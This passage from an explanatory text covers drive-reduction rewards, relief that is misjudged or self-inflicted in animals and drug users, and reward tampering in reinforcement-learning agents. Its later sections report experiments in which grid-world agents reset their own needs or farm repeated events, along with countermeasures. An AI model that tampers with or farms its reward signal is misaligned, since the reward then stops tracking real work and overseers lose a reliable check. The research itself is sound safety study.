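For a learner that only chooses within pairs, relative scoring makes losses easier to learn from. An ordinary Q-learner soon stops choosing the worse symbol in each pair, so it learns little about it. In a winning pair, this hardly matters, because the better symbol's value rises towards 37.5 cents, above the worse symbol's value. In a losing pair, both values start at zero and fall. The worse symbol's value should fall further, but the learner seldom tries that symbol, so its value stays too high.

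Palminteri and colleagues fitted an ordinary Q-learner to people who saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose. The learned values of the two symbols ended 25.6 cents apart in winning pairs but only 15.9 cents apart in losing pairs, so the model wrongly predicted that people would do worse at avoiding losses. With V subtracted, the gaps were 17.3 cents in winning pairs and 15.1 cents in losing pairs, which did not differ significantly.

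Dividing by the stake also helps when little money is involved. For a learner that scores outcomes in euros, the average payoffs of the two symbols in a 10-cent pair differ by only 5 cents, so it might choose almost at random. Bavard and colleagues found that people did somewhat worse with small stakes than with large ones, but not by as much as such a learner would. Relative scoring may also suit the brain, because neurons can fire only within a limited range, and rescaling lets them use all of it for the differences that matter at the moment.

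A learner can get these benefits without making mistakes later. Subtracting V changes every value in a pair by the same amount, so a learner that remembers V can add it back when comparing symbols from different pairs. For the symbol that loses a quarter of the time, −25 + 12.5 gives the true average of −12.5 cents. For the symbol that wins a quarter of the time, 25 − 12.5 gives +12.5. If the learner has also divided by the stake, it has to remember the stake and multiply by it before adding V.

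An engineer can easily build this into an artificial learner if the learner can tell which setting each option came from. Within-trial contrast needs a different correction. In Zentall's model, the pigeon would have to store the level it reaches, which is 10 after either colour, instead of the rise, which is 11 or 18.

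## Relief that is misjudged, self-inflicted or coincidental

In Zentall's model, a pigeon overvalues a signal for food because it stores the size of an improvement, but the improvement is real. A learner can also be wrong about the improvement. It may misjudge how much an outcome relieves a need, overlook that the outcome helped create the need, or credit the outcome with relief that would have come anyway.

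### Reward before digestion

Because digestion is slow, Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain rewards eating and drinking according to an estimate based on taste and smell. If K is what a mouthful really adds to each internal variable and K̂ is the estimate, then

reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body itself changes by K, so the remaining need depends on what the body absorbs, even though the reward depends on what the mouth detects.

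They use this to explain a 1969 experiment by McFarland. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for drinking water. Then the green key stopped working and a yellow key appeared. Pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach in the other. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The animals that could drink pecked the yellow key more and more until their thirst faded. The others never pecked it much, although doing so would have relieved their thirst just as well.

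Water in the stomach did count towards quenching thirst. When McFarland gave animals part of their water by each route, they stopped working after the same total amount, however he divided it.

With the squared drive, an animal that is 8 units short of water gets a reward of 28 for drinking 2 units. If the water goes straight to the stomach instead, drive falls just as far, but the estimate and the reward are both zero. If the animal drinks half and the other half goes straight to the stomach, the estimate is 1 unit and the reward is 15. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, agents in this mixed condition pecked more slowly than agents that drank all their water, but both stopped at the same internal level.

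The estimate may not come only from the mouth. Keramati and Gutkin write that food delivered to the stomach fails to reward animals "in some cases", and cite work by de Araujo and colleagues on food reward without working taste receptors.

### Saccharin and salt

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like calorie-free saccharin because its sweet taste makes them overestimate how much it will relieve their hunger.

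Suppose an animal that is 8 units short of energy mistakes a sip of saccharin for 2 units of food. It gets a reward of 28 but is still 8 units short, so the next sip earns 28 again. Ten sips earn 280, although the animal's initial drive was only 64. The rewards no longer telescope, because each is calculated as if the sip cut the shortfall to 6, while the next is calculated from 8. To restore the limit, the learner would have to measure its drive after digestion and subtract the relief that did not occur.

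It could also correct the estimate. Duriez and colleagues built this into their model of rats that lack sodium:

new K̂ = K̂ + ε × (K − K̂)

Here ε is a learning rate. Their test case was lithium chloride, which supplies no sodium but which rats without prior experience can't tell from table salt (sodium chloride). In a ten-minute test by Fortin and Roitman, sodium-depleted rats drank about as much lithium chloride as sodium chloride. When they could choose between sodium chloride and potassium chloride, they drank very little potassium chloride.

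The model assumes that rats confuse sodium with lithium, giving both a single K̂ because they taste alike. It is more informative about how this estimate changes with experience. When simulated rats could choose between sodium and potassium, K̂ rose to the true value of a lick of sodium. With sodium and lithium, it settled at about half that value, because about half the licks supplied no sodium.

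That average is wrong for both drinks. If a lick of sodium supplies 2 units and a lick of lithium supplies none, the learner expects 1 unit from either. At a shortfall of 8, it gets a reward of 15 from each, but the correct rewards are 28 for sodium and 0 for lithium. The simulated rats needed more trials to reach their setpoint and drank more in total. Their estimate was right on average across the two drinks, but de Font-Reaulx's condition requires the signal to be right on average in each situation.

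When the simulated rats had only lithium, K̂ fell almost to zero within 25 minutes and they mostly stopped drinking. Duriez and colleagues predict the same for real rats. Testing this would be difficult because lithium chloride also makes rats ill, an effect the model leaves out.

By the same rule, saccharin should lose its appeal for an animal that never gets sugar. An animal that gets both and can't tell them apart should go on overvaluing saccharin and undervaluing sugar. Duriez and colleagues cite a study in which a taste triggered dopamine in mice only after they had learned that it came with nutrition. Salt seems to be partly an exception, since even the first taste triggers dopamine in rats that lack sodium.

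### Errors that average out

Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising reward also minimises drive, but they write that the proof holds only if K̂, the animal's estimate of the amount K that an outcome supplies, is unbiased. Even an unbiased estimate leaves a small error when drive is a curved function of the shortfall. Suppose drive is the square of the shortfall, a mouthful supplies 2 units, and an animal estimates 1 unit half the time and 3 units the other half. At a shortfall of 8, its reward is 15 or 39, which averages 27, while the correct reward is 28.

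With a squared drive and a shortfall of x, the reason is that

average of (x − K̂)² = (x − K)² + variance of K̂

The animal therefore overestimates the drive that will remain after the meal, so the reward is too low by the variance of the estimate, here 1. It will slightly undervalue foods whose effects it finds hard to judge, which could change its choice between two almost equally good foods.

### Eating past the setpoint

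Some foods seem to reward people and animals even after they have eaten enough. Keramati and Gutkin model such "hyperpalatable" foods, which are rich in fat, sugar or salt, by adding a bonus T that doesn't depend on need:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

The simulated agents started 50 units below their setpoint. Agents given ordinary food, for which T is zero, ate until they reached the setpoint and then stayed near it. Agents given a palatable food with the same nutritional content ate more in total and settled above the setpoint. Agents offered both foods preferred the palatable one and also settled above the setpoint.

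For a squared drive, a shortfall x and a meal of size k, the reward is

2xk − k² + T = 2k × (x + T/2k) − k²

The agent acts as if it were T/2k units hungrier than it is. Raising the setpoint by that amount would have the same effect. If k is 2 and T is 8, the shift is 2 units. A meal at the setpoint would normally give a reward of −4, but now gives 4, so the agent eats it. It keeps eating until it is at least 1 unit over the setpoint, then hovers around 2 units over as it burns energy and eats again.

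The formula also predicts that a more nutritious food causes a smaller shift if T stays the same. With a meal of 4 units, the shift is 1 unit. Experimenters could test this by varying the calories in a food without changing its taste.

The simulation shows that a constant bonus is enough to produce overeating, but it does not show that the brain adds such a bonus. Keramati and Gutkin base that idea on evidence such as experiments in which stimulating opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, made animals eat more fatty food.

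T is an error if the aim is to keep the body's energy level stable, because T makes it less stable. But if enjoying food is good in itself, T might be a fair reward for that enjoyment, and the agent overeats only if T exceeds what the enjoyment is worth.

### Drugs that deepen the need they relieve

Some drugs relieve a need that they also make worse. The user may judge the relief correctly each time and still be worse off for taking the drug.

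In the 1970s, Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain automatically counteracts strong feelings. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (Koob, 2013) explains how their *opponent-process theory* applies to drugs. A pleasant "a-process" begins soon after a dose and follows the drug's strength and duration. An unpleasant "b-process" begins later, fades slowly and grows with repeated use. The user feels the balance between the two.

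Suppose the a-process adds 10 points to a user's mood while the drug is active, and the b-process subtracts 2 after the first dose. The user's mood rises from 0 to 8, then falls to −2 as the drug wears off. After many doses, the b-process subtracts 9 and is still at full strength when the user takes the next dose. The drug now raises mood from −9 to 1. The improvement has grown from 8 to 10, although the user feels worse both on the drug and off it. A learner that scores only the improvement would value the drug more than it did at first.

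*Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis* (Koob and Le Moal, 2001) describes addiction as a spiral of this kind. In Koob's later account, the b-process has not faded completely when the user takes the next dose, so each cycle starts from a lower mood than the last. The system settles away from its normal level, which Koob calls an *allostatic* state. He attributes the decline to weaker activity in the brain's reward circuits and stronger activity in its stress systems.

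Evidence for the decline comes from experiments that measure the weakest electrical stimulation of the brain's reward pathways that an animal will work for. Drugs of abuse lower this threshold, and withdrawal from cocaine, amphetamine, opioids, cannabinoids, nicotine or alcohol raises it, in some cases for up to a week. Koob also reports that drugs which block a stress signal called CRF prevent these increases and reduce compulsive-like drug taking in animals with long access to a drug. This suggests that the deficit contributes to drug taking.

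*Motivating Effects of Negative-hedonic Valence Encoded in Engrams* reports that alcohol reversed the negative state of alcohol-dependent rats in withdrawal. The paper's interpretation is that this relief made alcohol more valuable to the rats, which led to more drinking and deeper withdrawal.

The relief from such a drug can greatly overstate its value. Suppose a person has a drive of 2 every evening. A dose brings it to 0, but the next evening it returns 1 point higher than before. Over ten evenings, the doses bring relief of 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 11, for a total of 65. On the eleventh evening, before another dose, the drive is 12, whereas without the drug it would still be 2.

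The full drive-reduction reward also subtracts the rises in the deficit between doses, which total 75. The sum is −10, the amount by which the person's condition has worsened. But the learner must also attribute those rises to the drug. Relief follows a dose quickly, whereas the deficit builds up over the next day, when the person might blame it on work or lack of sleep.

### A rising setpoint for cocaine

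Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, model this process as a change in the setpoint. Cocaine quickly raises an internal variable, which they think is related to the effects of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Each dose also slightly raises the variable's setpoint, which slowly falls during abstinence. The agent plans its actions by predicting how much each will reduce its distance from the setpoint.

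The model explains a well-known finding about rats that can give themselves cocaine. If they have access for one hour a day, their intake stays low and stable, but if they have access for six, it climbs over several days to a level 200 percent greater.

Suppose the setpoint rises by 0.7 points for each hour of access and falls by 0.1 for each hour without it, but never below its original level. One hour of access adds 0.7, which disappears well before the next session. Six hours add 4.2, and the other 18 hours remove only 1.8, so the setpoint rises by 2.4 points a day. At three hours, the gain and loss are both 2.1. Three hours was also the longest daily access that didn't lead to escalation in the simulations by Keramati and colleagues.

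A higher setpoint leads to higher intake because the body eliminates more cocaine when more is present. If the body removes a tenth of the drug in a given time, maintaining a level of 10 takes 1 unit of cocaine, while maintaining a level of 30 takes 3.

With one set of parameters, the model also reproduced the effects of punishment. When researchers paired cocaine with electric shocks, both groups of rats soon took much less of it. After the shocks stopped, rats with a history of six-hour access resumed their old rate within 45 minutes, while the others were still taking less after three sessions. In the model, a larger deficit makes an agent more likely to try the lever again and discover that the shocks have ended.

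Keramati and colleagues also tested the prediction that a rat with a higher setpoint would both work for smaller doses and take more infusions at its fastest rate. Data from 17 rats showed the expected relationship (p < 0.01).

For the other, they cut the dose without warning from 1 to 0.125 milligrams halfway through a two-hour session. In earlier models, a rat takes cocaine as soon as its cocaine level falls to the setpoint, so it should switch to a faster steady rate. In the new model, the rat lets its level fall further because it expects a full dose to restore it. When the dose is smaller than expected, the rat has to catch up with a burst of infusions. In 21 rats, the first two intervals between infusions after the cut were significantly shorter than later ones.

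These results support the idea that rats regulate cocaine around a target, but they don't show that cocaine raises the target. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective measure of a rat's deficit apart from its drug taking. Most laboratory animals learn to take cocaine, but under the model the first dose brings relief only if the animal already has a deficit. The researchers suggest that bare cages leave animals understimulated, and cite the "Rat Park" experiment, in which rats in a large, social colony drank much less morphine than rats that lived alone.

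### Drug seeking without withdrawal

Even in this model, a deficit can't explain every relapse. In one experiment, rats with a history of six-hour access to cocaine stopped pressing a lever that no longer delivered it, but started again when researchers injected them with cocaine. In the model, the injection reduces the deficit, and a large injection temporarily takes the agent past its setpoint. Keramati and colleagues' explanation is that the agent has learned that the lever is useless when it has no cocaine in its system, but still expects the lever to work when cocaine is present.

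Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue more generally that withdrawal is neither necessary nor sufficient for addiction. In their rival theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more responsive to drugs and their cues, so users can want a drug more without liking it more.

Their main evidence is that people often relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. Cocaine can also be addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms are often mild. One study of cocaine users found no lasting disruption of mood or biology during 28 days of abstinence. Koob would reply that changes in the reward system persist after detoxification. But the raised thresholds in animals lasted up to a week, so attributing a relapse months later to a deficit requires evidence of one that lasts longer.

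Cues also affect craving in ways that a growing deficit can't explain. Robinson and Berridge note that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then start to feel it towards the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. If craving depended only on how long they had gone without nicotine, it would build up throughout the flight.

In another study, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too low for them to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. This is evidence against the idea that people take drugs only for effects they notice, but weaker evidence against drive reduction, because relief in the technical sense doesn't have to be felt.

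Robinson and Berridge report that rats taking cocaine in short binges with pauses between them show more addiction-like behaviour than rats with either one or six hours of continuous access. This is a more direct challenge to the setpoint model, which doesn't obviously predict the result because pauses should give a raised setpoint time to recover.

Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to avoid withdrawal, and that withdrawal can make a drug more attractive. Koob allows that sensitization may play a part, especially before opponent processes take over. They disagree mainly about whether withdrawal or sensitization matters more once someone is addicted. Self-inflicted deficits can help explain why regular users take more and more, but they explain relapse long after withdrawal less convincingly.

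### Relief that would have come anyway

People tend to treat a problem when it is at its worst. If the problem varies from day to day, it will probably be milder the next day whatever they do. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average.

Suppose a person's headaches produce a drive of 2, 5 or 8, each equally likely on any day and unaffected by the day before. The person drinks a herbal tea only on days when the drive is 8, and the tea does nothing. The drive on the following day averages 5.

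| Drive today | Action | Average drive tomorrow | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Drink tea | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | Do nothing | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Do nothing | 5 | −3 |

A learner that stores one value for each action will value the tea at about 3 and doing nothing at about −1.5. More experience doesn't correct this, because drinking the tea is followed by an average improvement of 3. Penalizing rises in drive doesn't correct it either, because the table already includes those penalties and the rewards average zero over the three kinds of day. Squaring the drive makes the error larger. The worst days then have a drive of 64 and the average is 31, so the useless tea gets an average reward of 33.

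If bad days tend to follow bad days, the effect is smaller. When the average and spread of the drive stay constant and tomorrow's expected drive changes in proportion to today's, the expected improvement without treatment is

(1 − ρ) × (drive today − average drive)

Here ρ is the correlation between one day and the next. In the headache example ρ is 0, so the whole difference of 3 disappears. If ρ were 0.5, the expected improvement would be 1.5. If ρ were 1, each day would be the same as the last, and any improvement would be evidence that the tea worked.

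In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an exceptionally smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors mistakenly concluded that criticism helped and praise did harm. Landings vary partly by chance, so the landing after an unusually good one is likely to be worse, and the landing after an unusually bad one is likely to be better, even if the instructor says nothing. Tversky and Kahneman point out that, by chance alone, people therefore tend to be rewarded for punishing others and punished for rewarding them.

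If the measurement of a need is noisy, an action can seem to relieve the need even when the need hasn't changed. Suppose a robot's battery stays at 50 percent while its gauge reads 40, 50 or 60 at random. If the robot runs a useless repair routine whenever the gauge reads 40, the next reading will average 50, and the routine will seem to have added an average of 10 percentage points of charge.

### Comparing with an untreated case

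To measure the tea's effect, the person needs to know what would have happened without it. On each day when the drive is 8, the person could toss a coin and drink the tea only on heads. The average drive falls from 8 to 5 with or without the tea, so the tea's effect is 3 − 3 = 0.

The comparison also works for a remedy that helps a little. If a pill lowers the next day's drive by 1, the drive will fall on average from 8 to 4 with the pill and from 8 to 5 without it. The raw reward is 4, but subtracting the fall of 3 that happens without the pill gives the pill's effect, 4 − 3 = 1. The same subtraction removes ordinary recovery, such as recovery from a cold that would have cleared up in a week.

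An artificial learner can make this comparison if its description of the state includes its current need. At a drive of 8, it would learn a value of 3 for both drinking the tea and doing nothing. But it must sometimes do nothing on its worst days. If it always drinks the tea on those days, and its stored value for doing nothing starts at zero, it will never learn that doing nothing is just as good. When leaving a need untreated is dangerous, a designer might prefer to use records of similar cases that went untreated.

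The untreated cases used for comparison must start from the same level of need as the treated ones. Comparing treated days with all untreated days would bring back the error, because the untreated days started out milder. Choosing at random whether to treat avoids this. If the only problem is a noisy gauge, a second reading also helps. The robot can use the first reading to decide whether to run its repair routine, then take a new one just before running it. The new reading and the one after the routine both average 50, so the routine gets no credit.

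The length of the comparison also matters when a drug deepens the need it relieves. On the eleventh evening of the earlier example, a dose would lower the user's drive from 12 to 0, and skipping it would leave the drive at 12. Researchers who tested only that dose would correctly measure a benefit of 12. To find the harm, they would have to compare ten evenings of use with ten evenings without the drug, after which the drive would be 12 for the user and 2 for someone who never started.

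## Agents that can reset their own needs

A faulty gauge can mislead a robot, but some artificial agents can also change the reading themselves. A cleaning robot with access to its own software might set its battery reading to "full" and collect the reward for charging without going near the dock. This is *tampering*, in which the agent changes the reading that determines its reward instead of meeting the need. In *farming*, the agent doesn't alter the reading but repeats a cycle in the world because one part of it is rewarded, as with the circling bicycle.

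Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between an agent rewriting the program that computes its reward and falsifying the information that the program receives. In one of their examples, an agent rewarded for the diamonds it sees in a goal area can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Resetting a need also falsifies the information, because the reward formula stays the same.

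Metoyer gave trained agents this option in experiments published in November 2026.

### Two tasks and three needs

The agents moved around small grid worlds. In the first task, DoorKey, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In the second, KeyCorridor, it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. It could see only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. An agent that finished on step t of a possible T earned a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/T, so reaching the DoorKey goal on step 17 earned about 0.98. An agent that ran out of time earned nothing.

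Untrained agents rarely reach the goal by chance, so Metoyer added a drive-reduction reward for progress. Each agent had needs to explore, grasp and open. All three started at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount at every step, up to 1. A new view lowered the need to explore by 0.1. In DoorKey, picking up an object removed the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door removed the need to open. In KeyCorridor, only the key and the locked door counted.

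The squared drive therefore started at 0.75, and the first pick-up earned about 0.25. An unmet need reached its maximum after 80 steps at a growth rate of 1/160 per step, and after 10 steps at a rate of 1/20.

The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. After each batch of 2,048 steps, PPO estimates every action's *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than the agent had expected. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but limits how much one update can change these probabilities. In some runs, Metoyer also used *advantage normalisation*, which rescales the advantages within each quarter of a batch to average zero and have a standard spread. Each run lasted about two million steps.

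Agents had seven actions, one of which normally did nothing. In the reset condition, that action set all three needs to zero. The usual formula then gave the agent a reward equal to its whole current drive, so a reset on the first step gave a reward of 0.75.

### The best policy still solves the task

An agent that can reset its needs can still earn at most 0.75 from relief in one episode. If it fails the task, it gets no task reward, so its total is also at most 0.75.

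An agent that resets its needs and also reaches the goal can earn about twice as much as one that only resets them. If it resets its needs on the first step and reaches the DoorKey goal 17 steps later, then with a discount factor of 0.99 it earns 0.75 for the reset and about 0.82 for the goal. The total is about 1.57, minus a small penalty for needs that grow back on the way.

Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution and replaying it. At a growth rate of 1/160, the shortest solution earned at least 1.42 on every DoorKey layout and 1.54 on every KeyCorridor layout. Adding one or two well-timed resets raised these minimums to 1.48 and 1.56.

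The shortest path earned too little only in DoorKey at a growth rate of 1/20, a setting Metoyer never combined with resets. Needs grew so quickly there that this path earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again on the way raised the minimum to 0.97. So on every sampled layout, some path that solved the task earned more than any path that failed.

The best policy uses the reset but gains little from it. On a smaller grid where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, the reset action added 0.012 points at a growth rate of 1/160 and 0.048 at 1/40.

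### What the reset action did to learning

A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes over the last tenth of training. In DoorKey, Metoyer ran each of four settings 20 times with the reset action and 20 times without it:

| Need growth | Advantage normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
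| 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| All settings | | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

In KeyCorridor, agents solved the task in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of 20 with it.

Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone. With normalisation on, these agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to 20 runs, but when agents could reset those needs, they solved it in only 1, fewer than with no extra reward. With normalisation off, agents trained on the task reward alone never solved DoorKey, so the same comparison is uninformative.

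The agents with a reset action kept their needs low. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the 200 layouts, their drive averaged between 0.02 and 0.04, and they collected 93 to 96 percent of the maximum relief. Their total reward was about 0.7, less than half the total for the best paths that solved the task. During training, they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent.

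### Did the agents learn to tamper?

All 80 DoorKey runs with a reset action met Metoyer's definition of a "tamperer", which required at least one reset per episode. But an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would make about 91 resets in a 640-step episode, so the label mostly reflects episode length and does not show that the agents learned to tamper and stopped pursuing the task.

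The agents with a reset action behaved close to randomly. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum with seven actions is 1.95. Median entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings with a reset action, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without one.

The agents also did not always favour the reset. A random agent would use it on 14.3 percent of steps. At a growth rate of 1/160, the trained agents used it on 6.1 percent of steps with normalisation and 9.6 percent without. At 1/40, they used it on 27.0 percent with normalisation and 18.9 percent without. They had apparently learned to reset more often when needs grew faster, but little else. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, and considers this safer than saying it learned to tamper.

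The reward favoured finishing the task, so the failure came from learning. This is a gap in the safety case for bounded goals, because a limit on reward can remove the incentive to abandon a task but can't guarantee that an agent will learn it. The analysis by Everitt and colleagues covers a different problem, which is when tampering could help an agent get more reward. That kind of analysis can reveal an incentive to reset needs once or twice, but not that a learner will fail at everything else.

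Metoyer offers an untested explanation. A nearly random agent resets its needs so often that it already collects most of the available relief, so it can learn little from the relief except when to reset. Resets also bring frequent rewards, while the goal reward is rare, and normalisation may let the frequent rewards outweigh the goal reward.

The training records fit the first part of this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but ended up failing, only 7 had begun to learn the task before getting worse. The rest seem to have reached the goal by chance without learning from it. The records can't show whether normalisation caused the failures, because agents also failed with normalisation off, both with the reset action and with the task reward alone.

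Resets also remove the guidance that the needs provided. Ten steps after a reset, at a growth rate of 1/160, the need to grasp is only about 0.06, and picking up the key earns 0.004 instead of 0.25. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents trained on the task reward alone didn't have this guidance either and still solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs.

### Charging for each reset

Metoyer then subtracted a cost for every reset, in DoorKey with a growth rate of 1/160 and normalisation on:

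| Cost per reset | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 per reset is small compared with the 0.75 that an agent can earn from its first reset, but later resets earn much less because each is rewarded only for how much the need has grown since the last one. If an agent resets at random on one step in seven, and we ignore its other sources of relief, each later reset earns about 0.009 points on average. A penalty of 0.01 roughly cancels that gain, while a penalty of 0.1 makes random resetting a clear loss.

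On the small grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for it exceeds 0.0114. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the point at which PPO recovers could be anywhere in that range. Even at 0.1, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still reset their needs at least once per episode. Their success rate averaged 60 percent over all of training, compared with 82 percent at a penalty of 1 and 90 percent without a reset action, so they learned more slowly.

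Penalizing resets requires the designer to know which action is the exploit. Everitt and colleagues analyse a more general approach, which bases reward on the history of what the agent observed and did. Metoyer's program could have recalculated each need from the record of new views, pick-ups and door changes, so that resets had no effect on reward. This works only if the agent can't falsify the record and the record shows whether the agent has made progress.

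### Farming the key

Metoyer looked for farming in runs without the reset action. An agent counted as a farmer if it averaged more than five paid repeats per episode, such as picking the key up again. In DoorKey with normalisation on, farming became more common as needs grew faster:

| Growth per step | Runs with farming |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
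| 1/40 | 9 of 20, in each of two sets |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 10 of 10 |

The runs at 1/80 and 1/20 used an earlier version of the rule. Under the later version, the count at 1/20 is 9 of 10.

Faster growth makes repeating more tempting, because picking up the key again after the same short pause earns 64 times as much at a growth rate of 1/20 as at 1/160. The need has grown eight times as far, and the drive squares it. But the full reward also penalizes that growth, and agents that farmed the key neglected their other needs. At 1/20, the needs to explore and open stayed close to 1, which alone kept the drive near 2. Total relief was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, so farming was a mistake when measured by the full reward.

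The fixed bonus that Metoyer used as a control had a different effect. Agents farmed it in all 20 runs, even with normalisation off. They averaged about 297 pick-ups and 77 points per episode, far more than the maximum of 1 point for solving the task.

With the drive-reduction reward, turning off normalisation eliminated farming. At a growth rate of 1/40, agents farmed in 27 of 60 runs with normalisation and in none of 60 without it. Metoyer still advises against turning it off, because agents trained on the task reward alone never solved DoorKey without normalisation, and because turning it off didn't prevent the failures with the reset action.

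Farming didn't last in KeyCorridor. At a growth rate of 1/20, the typical agent made about 28 key pick-ups per episode for a time, but by the end of training every run had solved the task. KeyCorridor was the easier of the two tasks to learn, so agents may have found the goal reward before farming became a habit.

### Nine failed predictions

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments. They amount to 23 hypotheses, of which 9 failed:

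| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula combining need growth, discount factor and bonus size predicts farming | Lowering the discount factor should have nearly ended farming, but 7 of 10 runs still farmed |
| Agents don't farm events that pay only once | The rule labelled all 10 runs as farming, although replays showed agents prolonging episodes without repeating events |
| Farming takes hold before agents find the goal | Starting agents in the goal room early in training left 10 of 20 farming, against 9 of 20 otherwise |
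| Larger bonuses increase farming unless normalisation cancels their size | With normalisation off, no agent farmed at any bonus size |
| Needs that grow back speed up learning | Agents first solved the task after a median of 312,000 steps with growth and 283,000 without |
| Normalisation leads more agents to reset repeatedly | Every agent did so with or without it |
| At a cost of 0.1, agents keep resetting and fail | All 20 runs solved the task |
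| Farming also appears in KeyCorridor | No run was still farming at the end |
| Agents start to learn the task, then lose it to resets | Only 7 of 77 runs fit this pattern |

The last of these failures led Metoyer to explain the main result as agents never acquiring a skill, rather than losing it. The result on speed matters for designing such rewards because the agents in DoorKey seem to have benefited from being rewarded for the key and the door, not from having needs that returned.

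The evidence that Metoyer made these predictions in advance is limited. Digital fingerprints show that the later prediction files haven't changed since Metoyer recorded them, but the recording times are self-reported. Metoyer checked only after the experiments that solving was the best policy, and that check assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, which the trained agents could not.

The larger limits are that Metoyer tested only two small tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, with almost fixed settings. PPO normally includes a small bonus for keeping a policy random, and Metoyer didn't vary it. Since the failed agents were nearly random, a smaller bonus might have changed the result. The reset was also always within reach and usually carried no penalty, whereas a real robot might have to work to find a way into its own sensors.

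### The same shortcut with a different reward

Nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment yet, but the same researcher followed it up in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), asking whether an automated search for good rewards would find one that resists resets. Each candidate reward had four needs, tied to new views, pick-ups, drops, and changes to doors or boxes. The search varied how much each need mattered, how far an event relieved it, and how fast it grew back. It kept the rewards that helped agents learn best on two training tasks.

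Agents trained with one of the selected rewards solved DoorKey in all 20 runs. On a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had never used, they averaged 46 percent success over training, compared with less than 1 percent with the task reward alone.

Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with a free reset. Average success fell from 83 to 14 percent, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4. In a separate set of runs, agents trained on task reward alone averaged 29 percent success. Near the end of training, agents with the free reset used it on 7.9 percent of steps, again less often than a random agent would.

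This version fixed some weaknesses of the earlier study. Metoyer posted the plan in a public, time-stamped repository before the search began, and corrected a program that had missed some door changes and pick-ups. But the reset test used one task and the same PPO settings, so it is weak evidence about other learners. It does show that the failure isn't limited to one hand-made reward. Nothing in the search penalized rewards vulnerable to resets, because its training tasks contained no reset action. Metoyer recommends including likely exploits in the tasks used for selection.

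### A television the agent controls

Agents in an earlier experiment could generate their own reward in a different way. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. Agents with only this reward never found the room. Agents that also earned a curiosity reward, equal to their error in predicting what would happen next, usually learned to reach it every time.

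The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents learned much more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

Watching television could well have been the best policy under the reward these agents received. Prediction error has no limit like Metoyer's 0.75, and even an agent with a perfect model of the maze can't predict a random channel. Suppose each channel change earns 0.1 for surprise. With a discount factor of 0.99, changing channels forever is worth 10, more than a single goal reward of 1. If each change earns only 0.005, the total is 0.5, and the goal may be worth more. Burda and colleagues didn't calculate which case applied to their maze, so their result could reflect a bad reward, slow learning or both.

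In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) still describe the problem as open and propose rewarding an agent for improvement in its predictions rather than for prediction error. The agent learns nothing from random channels, so this reward should fade to zero in front of the television. In their tests, agents with this reward explored more of a noisy maze than agents with earlier curiosity rewards. The reward resembles drive reduction, with prediction error as the deficit, which raises the question of what would happen if an agent could erase what it had learned. Metoyer describes a similar case, a novelty reward with a memory the agent can reset, as untested.

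### A drug in the game of Snake

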